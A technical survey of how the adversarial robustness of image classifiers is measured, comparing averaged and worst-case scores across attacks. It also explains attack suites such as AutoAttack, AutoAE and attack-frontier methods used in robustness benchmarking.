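Suppose an evaluator runs k attacks on the same n test images. Let s(i, a) equal 1 if the model still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The results fill a grid with one row per image and one column per attack, and the three scores are

average = (1/k) Σₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, a)

strongest single attack = minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, a)

per-example worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ s(i, a)

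To find the accuracy under the strongest single attack, the evaluator averages each attack's column and takes the lowest average. The per-example worst case uses the same two operations in the opposite order, taking the minimum of each example's row and then averaging those minimums.

The per-example worst-case accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. For any attack b in the set and any image i, minₐ s(i, a) ≤ s(i, b), because the minimum includes b. Averaging both sides over the images shows that the per-example worst case is at most the accuracy under b. This holds for every b, including the strongest attack. The accuracy under the strongest attack is in turn at most the average accuracy across the attacks, because the lowest of k numbers never exceeds their mean.

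True robust accuracy is at or below all three. If the model labels an image correctly under every permitted change, it also labels the k altered versions correctly, so that image's minimum is 1. Every image that counts towards true robust accuracy therefore counts towards the per-example worst case too, and

true robust accuracy ≤ per-example worst case ≤ strongest single attack ≤ average

None of the three scores can be lower than the true robust accuracy, so the lowest is always at least as close to it as the others. The lowest score equals the accuracy under the strongest single attack only when that attack broke every image that any of the attacks broke.

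The proof assumes that every altered image lies within the permitted region. If a bug lets one attack exceed ε, the per-example worst case can fall below true robust accuracy. It counts every invalid success in full, whereas an average over the attacks would reduce the effect. Evaluators can guard against this by checking the perturbation size and predicted label of every successful adversarial example before counting it. They should also count the unaltered image as one of the attacks, because an attack sometimes changes a wrong prediction into a correct one.

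The average score is the model's expected accuracy against an adversary who picks one of the k attacks at random. The score under the strongest single attack is its accuracy against an adversary who knows which attack works best overall but has to use it on every image. The per-example worst case is its accuracy against an adversary who tries every attack on each image and keeps whichever works.

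### Two models that change places

Suppose models P and Q both classify the same ten images correctly before attacks A, B and C are run on each image. Against model P, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 4, B on images 3 to 6, and C only on image 7. Against model Q, each attack succeeds on images 1 to 5.

| Model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average | Strongest single attack | Per-example worst case |
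|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model P is more accurate than Q under each of the three attacks, so it also has the higher average accuracy and the higher accuracy under the strongest attack. But the attacks fool P on different images, and P classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under all three. Someone who can choose the attack for each image will therefore fool P on seven of the ten images (70%) and Q on five (50%).

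Another defect of the average is that a useless attack raises it. Suppose the evaluator adds an attack D that fools neither model on any image. P's average rises from 70% to 77.5% and Q's from 50% to 62.5%, although neither model has changed. Running attack A twice on P would instead lower its average to 67.5%. The other two scores stay the same in both cases. An extra attack can only lower those scores or leave them unchanged, so an evaluator can't make a model look better by adding attacks.

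The three accuracies alone are not enough to work out P's 30%. The attacks break 4, 4 and 1 images, so together they break at least 4 (if they overlap as much as possible) and at most 9 (if they don't overlap at all). The per-example worst case could therefore be anything from 10% to 60%. To narrow this range, a reader needs the results for individual images, which a table of accuracies leaves out.

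### Attack bundling

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes an addition to CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, that computes the worst case for each example. Goodfellow calls the method "attack bundling" because it merges several attacks into one stronger attack that keeps the best adversarial example for each image. He doesn't claim the principle is new. Choosing the strongest attack for each situation is common practice in computer security, and Athalye and colleagues had briefly described it for adversarial accuracy earlier that year.

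Goodfellow works with error rates, which are one minus accuracy, so the worst case is the maximum error rate and each attack gives a lower bound on it. He compares bundling with two common kinds of table. One is the many-attack table, which lists only the error rate under each attack. Authors often use such tables to argue that a defence is strong because it does well against many attacks. In his invented example, a model has an error rate of 1% without an attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The model does well against two of the three, and its average error under attack is about 38%, but an adversary would use the attack that succeeds 99% of the time.

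A worst-attack table adds a column with the maximum error rate, here 99%, which is enough to show that this defence is broken. But a low maximum doesn't show that a defence works. Goodfellow imagines a test set of n images and n attacks, where attack i makes the model misclassify only image i. Every attack has an error rate of 1/n, so the maximum is also 1/n, or 1% with 100 images. Yet every image has an attack that succeeds on it, so the bundled and true error rates are both 100%. As n grows, the gap between the maximum and the true error rate approaches 100 percentage points.

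A gap that large requires many attacks. If the strongest of k attacks breaks a share m of the images, all k together break at most km. For example, if the strongest of four attacks breaks 1% of the images, the bundled rate can't exceed 4%. The largest possible gap for k attacks is 1 − 1/k, or 75 percentage points for four attacks, which occurs when each attack breaks a different quarter of the images.

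Carlini and colleagues included the same rule in their 2019 checklist for evaluating defences. They ask authors to report

mean over x ∈ X of ( min over a ∈ A of f(a(x)) )

where X is the set of test inputs, A is the set of attacks, and f(a(x)) is 1 if the model labels the attacked input correctly. They call this strictly more useful than reporting results attack by attack. It also settles comparisons that otherwise end in a draw, in which one defence is more robust against attack X and another against attack Y. Such a result means little, they note, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Both defences still have to face the same threat model.

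This formula takes the minimum over attacks and then the mean over inputs. Taking the minimum over inputs too would make the score useless, because any model with a single vulnerable image would get zero. But the mean hides how vulnerable the weakest images are. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this objection to standard evaluations, and compares them with early tests of whether a model leaks its training data, which underestimated the risk by averaging over records. It proposes a separate audit to look for the inputs on which a defence is weakest, where a failure counts as more severe if it needs a smaller perturbation.

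Bundling can also save computation. Once one attack has broken an image, running the others on it can't change the score, so an evaluator can run each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. On model P, attack A would run on ten images, B on the six left after A, and C on the four left after B, for 20 runs instead of 30. The order affects the number of runs but not the final score. The random restarts of PGD work the same way, and Goodfellow points out that n restarts amount to bundling n attacks.

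### The dispute over DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues presented the DEEPSEC platform at a leading security conference in 2019. It re-implemented many attacks and defences and compared the defences by their average accuracy across attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, argued that the average was the wrong measure because security, unlike ordinary fault tolerance, requires a worst-case analysis.

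The choice affected DEEPSEC's conclusions. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave the highest "average security" to a defence abbreviated as NAT, but Carlini cites earlier attacks that left NAT less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training in every norm.

DEEPSEC's average also mixed attacks from different threat models. Carlini explains that a reported robustness of 60% would then describe an adversary who picks a threat model at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%), picks one of the study's attacks for that threat model at random, and fails 60% of the time. No attacker would behave this way. These probabilities depend on which attacks DEEPSEC happened to include, so adding a few more ℓ0 attacks would have changed every defence's score. A minimum across norms is meaningful, but it describes an adversary with a wider choice of perturbations.

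Carlini also raised the averaging on the project's GitHub page in 2019, under the title *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*. A DEEPSEC author agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee, but argued that in practice it is often relative or statistical. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe from every attack. On this view, an average captures overall differences between defences that all fail in the worst case. The author added that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is secure only within its perturbation limit, so its score isn't a true worst case either.

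Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy already allows for degrees of security. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the model of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend about 9%. Neither is perfectly secure, but the Mądry model is clearly more robust, and the two can be compared without averaging over attacks.

The Windows analogy is somewhat persuasive if the goal is to measure how much harm users will suffer. An average could measure this if its weights matched how often each attack occurs in practice. DEEPSEC's weights were not based on such frequencies, and attackers would change their methods once they learned which ones a defence stops. The point about the perturbation limit is correct, but it applies equally to the average, which also depends on the limits the evaluator sets.

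Switching to the per-example worst case wouldn't have repaired DEEPSEC's evaluation, because DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones. In a companion thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the DEEPSEC author said this was a deliberate choice to study an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The author also argued that the quality of an attack tailored to a defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best one. Carlini replied that the study had measured only whether adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, and should have said so wherever it drew general conclusions. Worst-case accuracy over many transferred examples is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be far above the true value.

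The per-example rule also needs results for every attack on the same images, which DEEPSEC didn't have. It compared two attacks that push an image towards the class the model finds least likely, one in a single step (LLC) and one in many steps (ILLC). Against a network with PGD adversarial training, LLC succeeded 39% of the time and ILLC 16.3%, so the weaker attack looked stronger. But Carlini found that DEEPSEC had tested the defence only on the examples that had fooled the undefended model, which were 134 out of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC had therefore fooled the defended network on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

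Faulty attack code distorts the average accuracy across attacks more than the per-example worst-case accuracy. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. The weaker version raises the average, but it raises worst-case accuracy only if it fails on images that no other attack in the set can break.

### How much the rule changes real scores

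Croce and Hein scored models by the per-example worst case over their AutoAttack suite and also published the result for each attack, so all three scores are available for the same models. The suite contains two versions of Auto-PGD, the FAB attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the black-box Square Attack. The table gives accuracy in percent on the CIFAR-10 test set for four of the models. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for the Xiao model, where it is 0.031.

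| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | Average | Strongest single attack | Per-example worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang 2020 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 31.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Xiao 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 43.0 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang 2019 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 48.8 | 29.10 | 26.93 |
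| Mądry 2018 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.7 | 44.28 | 44.04 |

The average is a poor measure of robustness here. It gives the Pang model 31.3%, although two of the attacks fool that model on every image. It also puts the Wang and Zhang model two points above the Mądry model, although the former's per-example worst-case accuracy is 17 points lower.

The step from the strongest single attack to the per-example worst case is much smaller. On the Xiao model, 2,044 of the 10,000 images survive Square Attack, and other attacks break 194 of these. FAB breaks no images on this model, so the two versions of Auto-PGD account for all 194. On the Mądry model, the other attacks break only 24 of the 4,428 images that survive targeted Auto-PGD. Across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison, the difference is less than half a point for 39 models and largest for the Wang and Zhang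 model, at 2.17 points. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that the strongest single attack often gives a figure very close to the per-example one.

These results show nothing close to the 100-point gap that Goodfellow warned could occur. In his own test on a digit classifier at ε = 0.3, a bundle of 40-step PGD, 1,000-step PGD and random noise was also only slightly stronger than 1,000-step PGD alone. Bundling several restarts of each attack helped more.

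Combining attacks is still worthwhile when it gains little over the strongest single attack, because an evaluator can't know in advance which attack that will be. Square Attack is the strongest on the Xiao model, FAB on the Wang and Zhang model, and targeted Auto-PGD on the Mądry model. Finding the strongest means running all of them on the full test set. If evaluators have kept the results for each image, they can then compute the per-example worst case without running any more attacks.

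Researchers have extended the rule from a fixed ε to the minimum distance at which each attack succeeds. For each image they take the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found:

d*(x) = minₐ dₐ(x)

Plotting the share of images with d*(x) > ε against ε gives the per-example worst case at every ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call this robustness–perturbation curve the attack frontier.

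Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used such a pool to judge individual attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their "optimality" score compares the area above each attack's curve with the area above the whole pool's curve. It is 100% if an attack matches the pool's smallest distance on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within the range of distances considered. The best ℓ∞ attack averaged 97.6% on five CIFAR-10 models and 99.2% on four ImageNet models. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 reached only 93.2% and 92.9%, so combining attacks seems to matter more there. No attack reached 100% under any norm. These percentages compare areas, so they don't translate directly into points of robust accuracy.

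The same experiments show why an average over attacks would be arbitrary. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, had about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried smaller perturbations. An average would depend on which library the evaluator had installed, but the minimum over a pool containing both versions is no higher than the better version's result.

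A frontier's accuracy depends on the attacks in its pool. Scionis and colleagues describe it as an empirical estimate relative to the attacks they ran, so an optimality of 99% means that an attack is nearly as good as the other attacks combined, not that it is within 1% of the true worst case.

### Attackers who get only a few tries

The per-example worst case assumes an adversary who can try every attack on an image before choosing one. Goodfellow accepts that real attackers may not have this freedom. An online service might ban an account that submits many suspicious variants of one image. An attacker might also learn which image to alter only at the last moment, and then have too little time to run several attacks, even with a perfect copy of the model.

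A ban doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can run all the attacks on a private copy and submit only the version that worked. For a black-box attacker who can't query the target, Goodfellow suggests testing the candidates on other models and submitting the one that fools the most of them. This attacker will do worse than the per-example worst case, because the chosen candidate may not fool the target.

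Robust accuracy doesn't depend on how many tries an attacker gets, and running ten attacks is just a more thorough search than running one. The number of tries matters when someone uses the figure to predict how often real attacks will succeed. If the threat model limits queries or time, the limit should apply to all the attacks combined, and the evaluator should measure what an adversary can achieve within it.

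### Models that answer at random

Some defences add randomness, so the model may give different answers to the same input. The proof that the per-example worst case is an upper bound then no longer holds, because an attack can appear to succeed by luck.

Adding attacks brings the score closer to the truth for a deterministic model, but can make it less accurate for a randomized one. Suppose a randomized model answers correctly 90% of the time on every input, whatever an attacker does. Its expected accuracy under the best possible attack is 90%. If an evaluator runs ten useless attacks, classifies each result once, and counts an image as robust only if the model was right all ten times, the chance of an image being counted as robust is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. More useless attacks would push the score towards zero.

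The remedy is to judge each attack by its average result over repeated runs. Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered version of each image that does best over m calls to the model. For six randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein similarly picked the attack on each image that performed best on average over five runs. Combining attacks lowered the score for three of the six by more than it did for any of the 46 deterministic models. The largest drop was from 30.1% under the strongest single attack to 26.3%.

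Some of that drop may also be luck. With only five runs, an attack can look better than it is on a particular image, and picking the best of several attacks favours lucky ones. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of runs and scoring it on a fresh set.

### Redundant attacks and lost information

Adding attacks makes a test stronger only if the new attacks find adversarial examples that the others miss. Suppose 1,000 images have adversarial examples and each of three attacks finds them for 800. If the attacks fail independently, all three miss only about 8 images. If the attacks are nearly identical, they miss mostly the same 200, and running all three triples the computation but finds few additional adversarial examples.

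PGD and the basic iterative method, for example, are almost identical apart from PGD's random starting point, so Carlini and colleagues recommend running one of them alongside a different kind of attack. They prefer a short table of diverse, carefully tuned attacks to a massive table of similar ones. A model can have similar accuracy under two attacks that break different images, as model P does under A and B, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify redundant attacks.

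Scionis and colleagues reduce the waste by dividing a fixed number of queries among the attacks in their pool, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Their procedure starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack improves the combined result most per added query, up to 1,000 queries per run. In the resulting ℓ1 suite, the main run of an attack called FMN received only 100 queries, because running it longer rarely found a smaller perturbation than the pool had already found.

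The individual results help explain why a model got its score. The Pang model's combined score of 0.00% means that it has no robustness at this limit, but the individual results show that it resists cross-entropy Auto-PGD almost completely. On the Xiao model, the black-box attack is more effective than all three white-box attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking and suggests that a better gradient attack might lower the score of 18.50% further. Goodfellow recommends keeping individual results in a separate table or graph for diagnosis, and using only the combined score to argue that a defence is strong.

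Running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break saves computation, but it makes the results less useful for diagnosis, because each later attack's success rate then describes only the harder images that remain. On model P, attack B would appear to break two images out of six, when it can break four out of ten. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing black-box and white-box attacks image by image, which requires running both on the same images. An evaluator without enough computation to run every attack on every image can still run them all on a random sample of a few hundred images, and use the faster sequential method for the rest.

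## Choosing a standard suite: AutoAttack and its alternatives

How well the per-example worst case measures robustness depends on which attacks the evaluator runs. Each attack should be strong by itself, and the attacks should fail on different models and images. The suite should also work without tuning, because the people who evaluate a new defence are usually its inventors, who have little incentive to search for the step size that breaks it. Finally, a suite can't become a common standard if it needs more compute than most laboratories have.

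Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 after finding that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could have poor evaluations. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works on every new defence without adjustment. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack. The user supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε.

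### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size α as it runs. It starts at α = 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, to explore the whole region, and later takes smaller steps to improve on the best point it has found. Each iteration computes

z = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 (z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) )

The point z is where an ordinary PGD step would end. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move (momentum). Suppose a colour value was originally 120, may range from 112 to 128, and has just risen from 122 to 124. If its gradient is positive, a step of 16 takes it to 140, which the projection clips to 128, so z is 128. The new value is 124 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 127.5. Unlike PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, Auto-PGD can therefore try values between the edges of the range.

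The attack decides whether to halve its step at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long first phase for exploring. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since

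At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have increased the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. The condition on the highest loss detects cycles in which most steps raise the loss a little and an occasional step loses all the gains. After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8/255, the step size can shrink from 16/255 to an eighth of 1/255 by iteration 93.

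Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models under ℓ∞ limits. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 models. It did worse mainly on models where a constant step of 2ε works best, which is a sign of gradient masking. The average gain was small. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single fixed-step version. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that users don't have to find the right step size for each model.

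### The difference of logits ratio loss

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on the scale of the logits by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the three largest are 4 (for the correct label), 1 and 0. The loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/400, which is still −0.75. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences. For any given image, rescaling the logits therefore leaves both the loss and its gradient with respect to the image unchanged.

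Croce and Hein found the DLR loss more reliable than the margin loss. On individual models, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because, if t has the third-largest logit, the original denominator equals z_y − z_t, so the loss is constant at −1 and its gradient is zero. The attack runs 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, even one other than the target.

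On models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), the targeted version lowered accuracy more than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.48 points. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the comparison used nine targeted runs and only five untargeted ones.

### FAB

Both versions of Auto-PGD look for the highest loss within ε. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the closest misclassified point instead, whatever its distance. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the observation that this would be easy if the logits were linear. The boundary where label t overtakes the correct label would be a flat surface, at an ℓ∞ distance of

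d = (z_y − z_t) / Σⱼ |∂z_t/∂xⱼ − ∂z_y/∂xⱼ|

If the correct logit leads by 2 and the sum in the denominator is 100, changing every colour value by 0.02 in the right direction closes the gap.

Real networks are not linear, so FAB recomputes this surface at every iteration. It finds the point on the surface nearest the current image and the point nearest the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. An older attack, DeepFool, uses only the current image, so it reaches the boundary quickly but often ends up farther from the original than necessary. FAB also overshoots the surface slightly to help it cross the real boundary. Once the model misclassifies the image, FAB records the distance, goes a tenth of the way back towards the original, and resumes the search from there to find closer adversarial examples.

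FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect it because the top and bottom of the fraction scale equally. FAB returns a distance for each image, so a single run estimates robust accuracy at every ε, although AutoAttack only checks whether that distance is within ε. The original FAB needs a gradient for every label at every iteration, which is too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs the targeted version, with nine target labels and 100 iterations for each.

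### Square Attack

Auto-PGD and FAB both fail if the gradients are useless. The last attack in the suite, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients and needs only the model's score for each label. It uses random search, proposing a random change to the input and keeping it only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label.

The attack is efficient because of the kinds of random changes it tries. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly making each colour in a stripe brighter or darker by ε. It then picks a square patch at a random position and, for each of the three colours, sets the whole patch to either ε above or ε below the original. Almost every colour value therefore stays at the edge of its permitted range, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie. Andriushchenko and colleagues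 chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are particularly sensitive to them.

The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first patches on a CIFAR-10 image are 29 pixels wide and cover about four fifths of it. After 4,000 queries, they are 4 pixels wide. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or after 5,000 queries.

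### What AutoAttack found in 2020

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. An image that none of the four attacks breaks requires about 9,700 forward and backward passes, more than half of them in Square Attack. The table shows how many of these passes each attack uses and how it performed on Croce and Hein's 49 deterministic models. The shortfall is the number of points by which an attack's score exceeded that of the best attack on the same model.

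| Attack | Budget | Passes per surviving image | Models with lower accuracy than published | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 iterations | 200 | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets × 100 iterations | 1,800 | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets × 100 iterations | about 2,700 | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

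The full suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for every model but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. One digit classifier fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, the original researchers had run PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation. Some of the small differences may be due to sampling, because several papers reported results on only part of the test set.

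The shortfalls are the best evidence for combining different kinds of attack. Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one model, and those models differ. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD fails on the Pang model and FAB on the Xiao model, while Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on the Chan model, where targeted Auto-PGD left 0.53%. Croce and Hein's figure of 70 points for Square Attack's shortfall seems too low, since their appendix includes another model on which Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left 0.01%.

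Targeted Auto-PGD is the safest choice for anyone who can run only one attack. Its largest shortfall was on the Xiao model, a network that passes on only the largest values in each layer. The network's output jumps as the image changes, so its gradients are poor predictors of the output for nearby images. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack on this model with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so AutoAttack's score of 18.50% was about ten points too high.

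Randomized models need a different version of the suite. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at every step, and Square Attack evaluates each change by its average effect over 20 runs. It leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise stops them from working. In all nine tests of this version, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

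### AutoAttack in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use AutoAttack as their default test, although the defences it broke in 2020 are now mostly of historical interest. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to concentrate on network design instead of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images at several values of ε, and attributes the suite's popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks.

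AutoAttack gets too much credit for checking convergence. Auto-PGD's checkpoints adjust the step size, but nothing in AutoAttack tests whether another 100 iterations would lower the measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommended the suite as a minimal test for any new defence and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack, so a paper that reports only an AutoAttack score has met only that minimum.

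### Building a suite by search

Croce and Hein chose the attacks in AutoAttack by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) describes AutoAE, a program that chooses attacks by testing them. It starts with an empty suite and a pool of attacks. At each step, it adds the attack and iteration count that break the most new images per iteration.

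Suppose attack A breaks 300 images in 50 iterations and attack B breaks 400 in 100. A breaks 6 images per iteration and B breaks 4, so AutoAE adds A. If A has already broken 250 of B's 400 images, B would now add only 150, or 1.5 per iteration. An attack C that breaks just 100 images in 50 iterations, none of which A can break, would add 2 per iteration, so AutoAE picks C before B. The rule thus favors attacks that break images the others miss, and nobody has to judge which attacks are different in kind.

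An attack's contribution can only shrink as the suite grows, because other attacks may already have broken the images it would break. Liu and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate that any suite from the same pool could reach in the same number of iterations. This guarantee is loose, since AutoAE may break as few as 32% of the images when the best suite breaks 50%. The guarantee also covers only the model and images that AutoAE used to build the suite.

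The more useful evidence comes from models that weren't used to build the suites. Liu and colleagues built one suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained model for each norm. They ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading models from RobustBench. AutoAE did at least as well as the existing suites on 44 models, and it lowered the best known figure for robust accuracy on 29. The improvements are mostly tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, AutoAE's robust accuracy figure was on average 0.08 points below AutoAttack's, or eight images in 10,000. On five ImageNet models, the improvement ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points.

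Liu and colleagues built a suite specifically for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in their ℓ∞ comparison and reported 46.3% accuracy, against 66.53% for their general suite. If the lower figure is correct, every standard evaluation overstated that model's robustness by about 20 points. The two figures are hard to reconcile because both suites draw on the same pool of attacks and have the same limit of 1,000 iterations. Checking the adversarial examples would show whether the lower figure is correct.

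### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

A lower score shows that one suite is better than another, but not how much room for improvement remains. AttackBench's optimality score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), gives a partial answer by measuring how close an attack comes to the attack frontier, the combined curve of a whole pool of attacks. Let ε₀ be the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. Then

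AOI = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so the product is 0.09. If the area is 0.030 under the frontier and 0.033 under the attack's curve, the AOI is 0.057/0.060, or 95%. Averaging over several models gives the attack's overall index.

To make the comparison fair, Cinà and colleagues wrap each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack at the limit. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, because many attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

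The rankings support AutoAttack's reliance on Auto-PGD. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD took the top two places, 0.1 points apart. FAB did not make the top five under any norm. No attack that ranked first used a fixed step size. But on ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD code averaged 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library averaged 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code had used cross-entropy, whereas AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default.

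### Suites with a fixed query budget

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) divide queries among attacks by a greedy rule like AutoAE's, but they measure improvement by the average AOI, so their method optimises the whole curve instead of the success rate at one ε. Every attack in the pool searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The pool includes a new version of Auto-PGD that lowers its perturbation limit after a success and raises it otherwise.

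The researchers built suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Each larger suite extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. The evaluator can stop early on a weak model because more queries can only lower its curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 can't reverse the order.

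The table compares the 12,000-query suites with AutoAttack on the 13 new models. The middle column uses the whole curve, and the columns to its right use only the standard limit for each norm, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | AOI at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the standard ε at least as low | Average difference in that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
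| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison of whole curves favours the new suites in several ways. The procedure selected them for their AOI, and the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack gives one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then flattens, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, most of the differences in AOI are a few tenths of a percentage point, so this error could affect the comparison.

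The ℓ2 result is more convincing because it also holds at the single ε for which AutoAttack was designed. AutoAttack reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 20.3%, while the new suite reduced it to 15.5%. For the most common test, ℓ∞ at the standard limit, AutoAttack is still slightly better and takes less computation. It averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, depending on how many images the model still classified correctly under attack. The new suites are better for an evaluator who wants the whole curve of accuracy against ε, since AutoAttack needs a separate run for every ε.

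A more serious weakness of the new suites is that they contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the suites don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. The suites would need to add a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack before they could replace AutoAttack as a general test.

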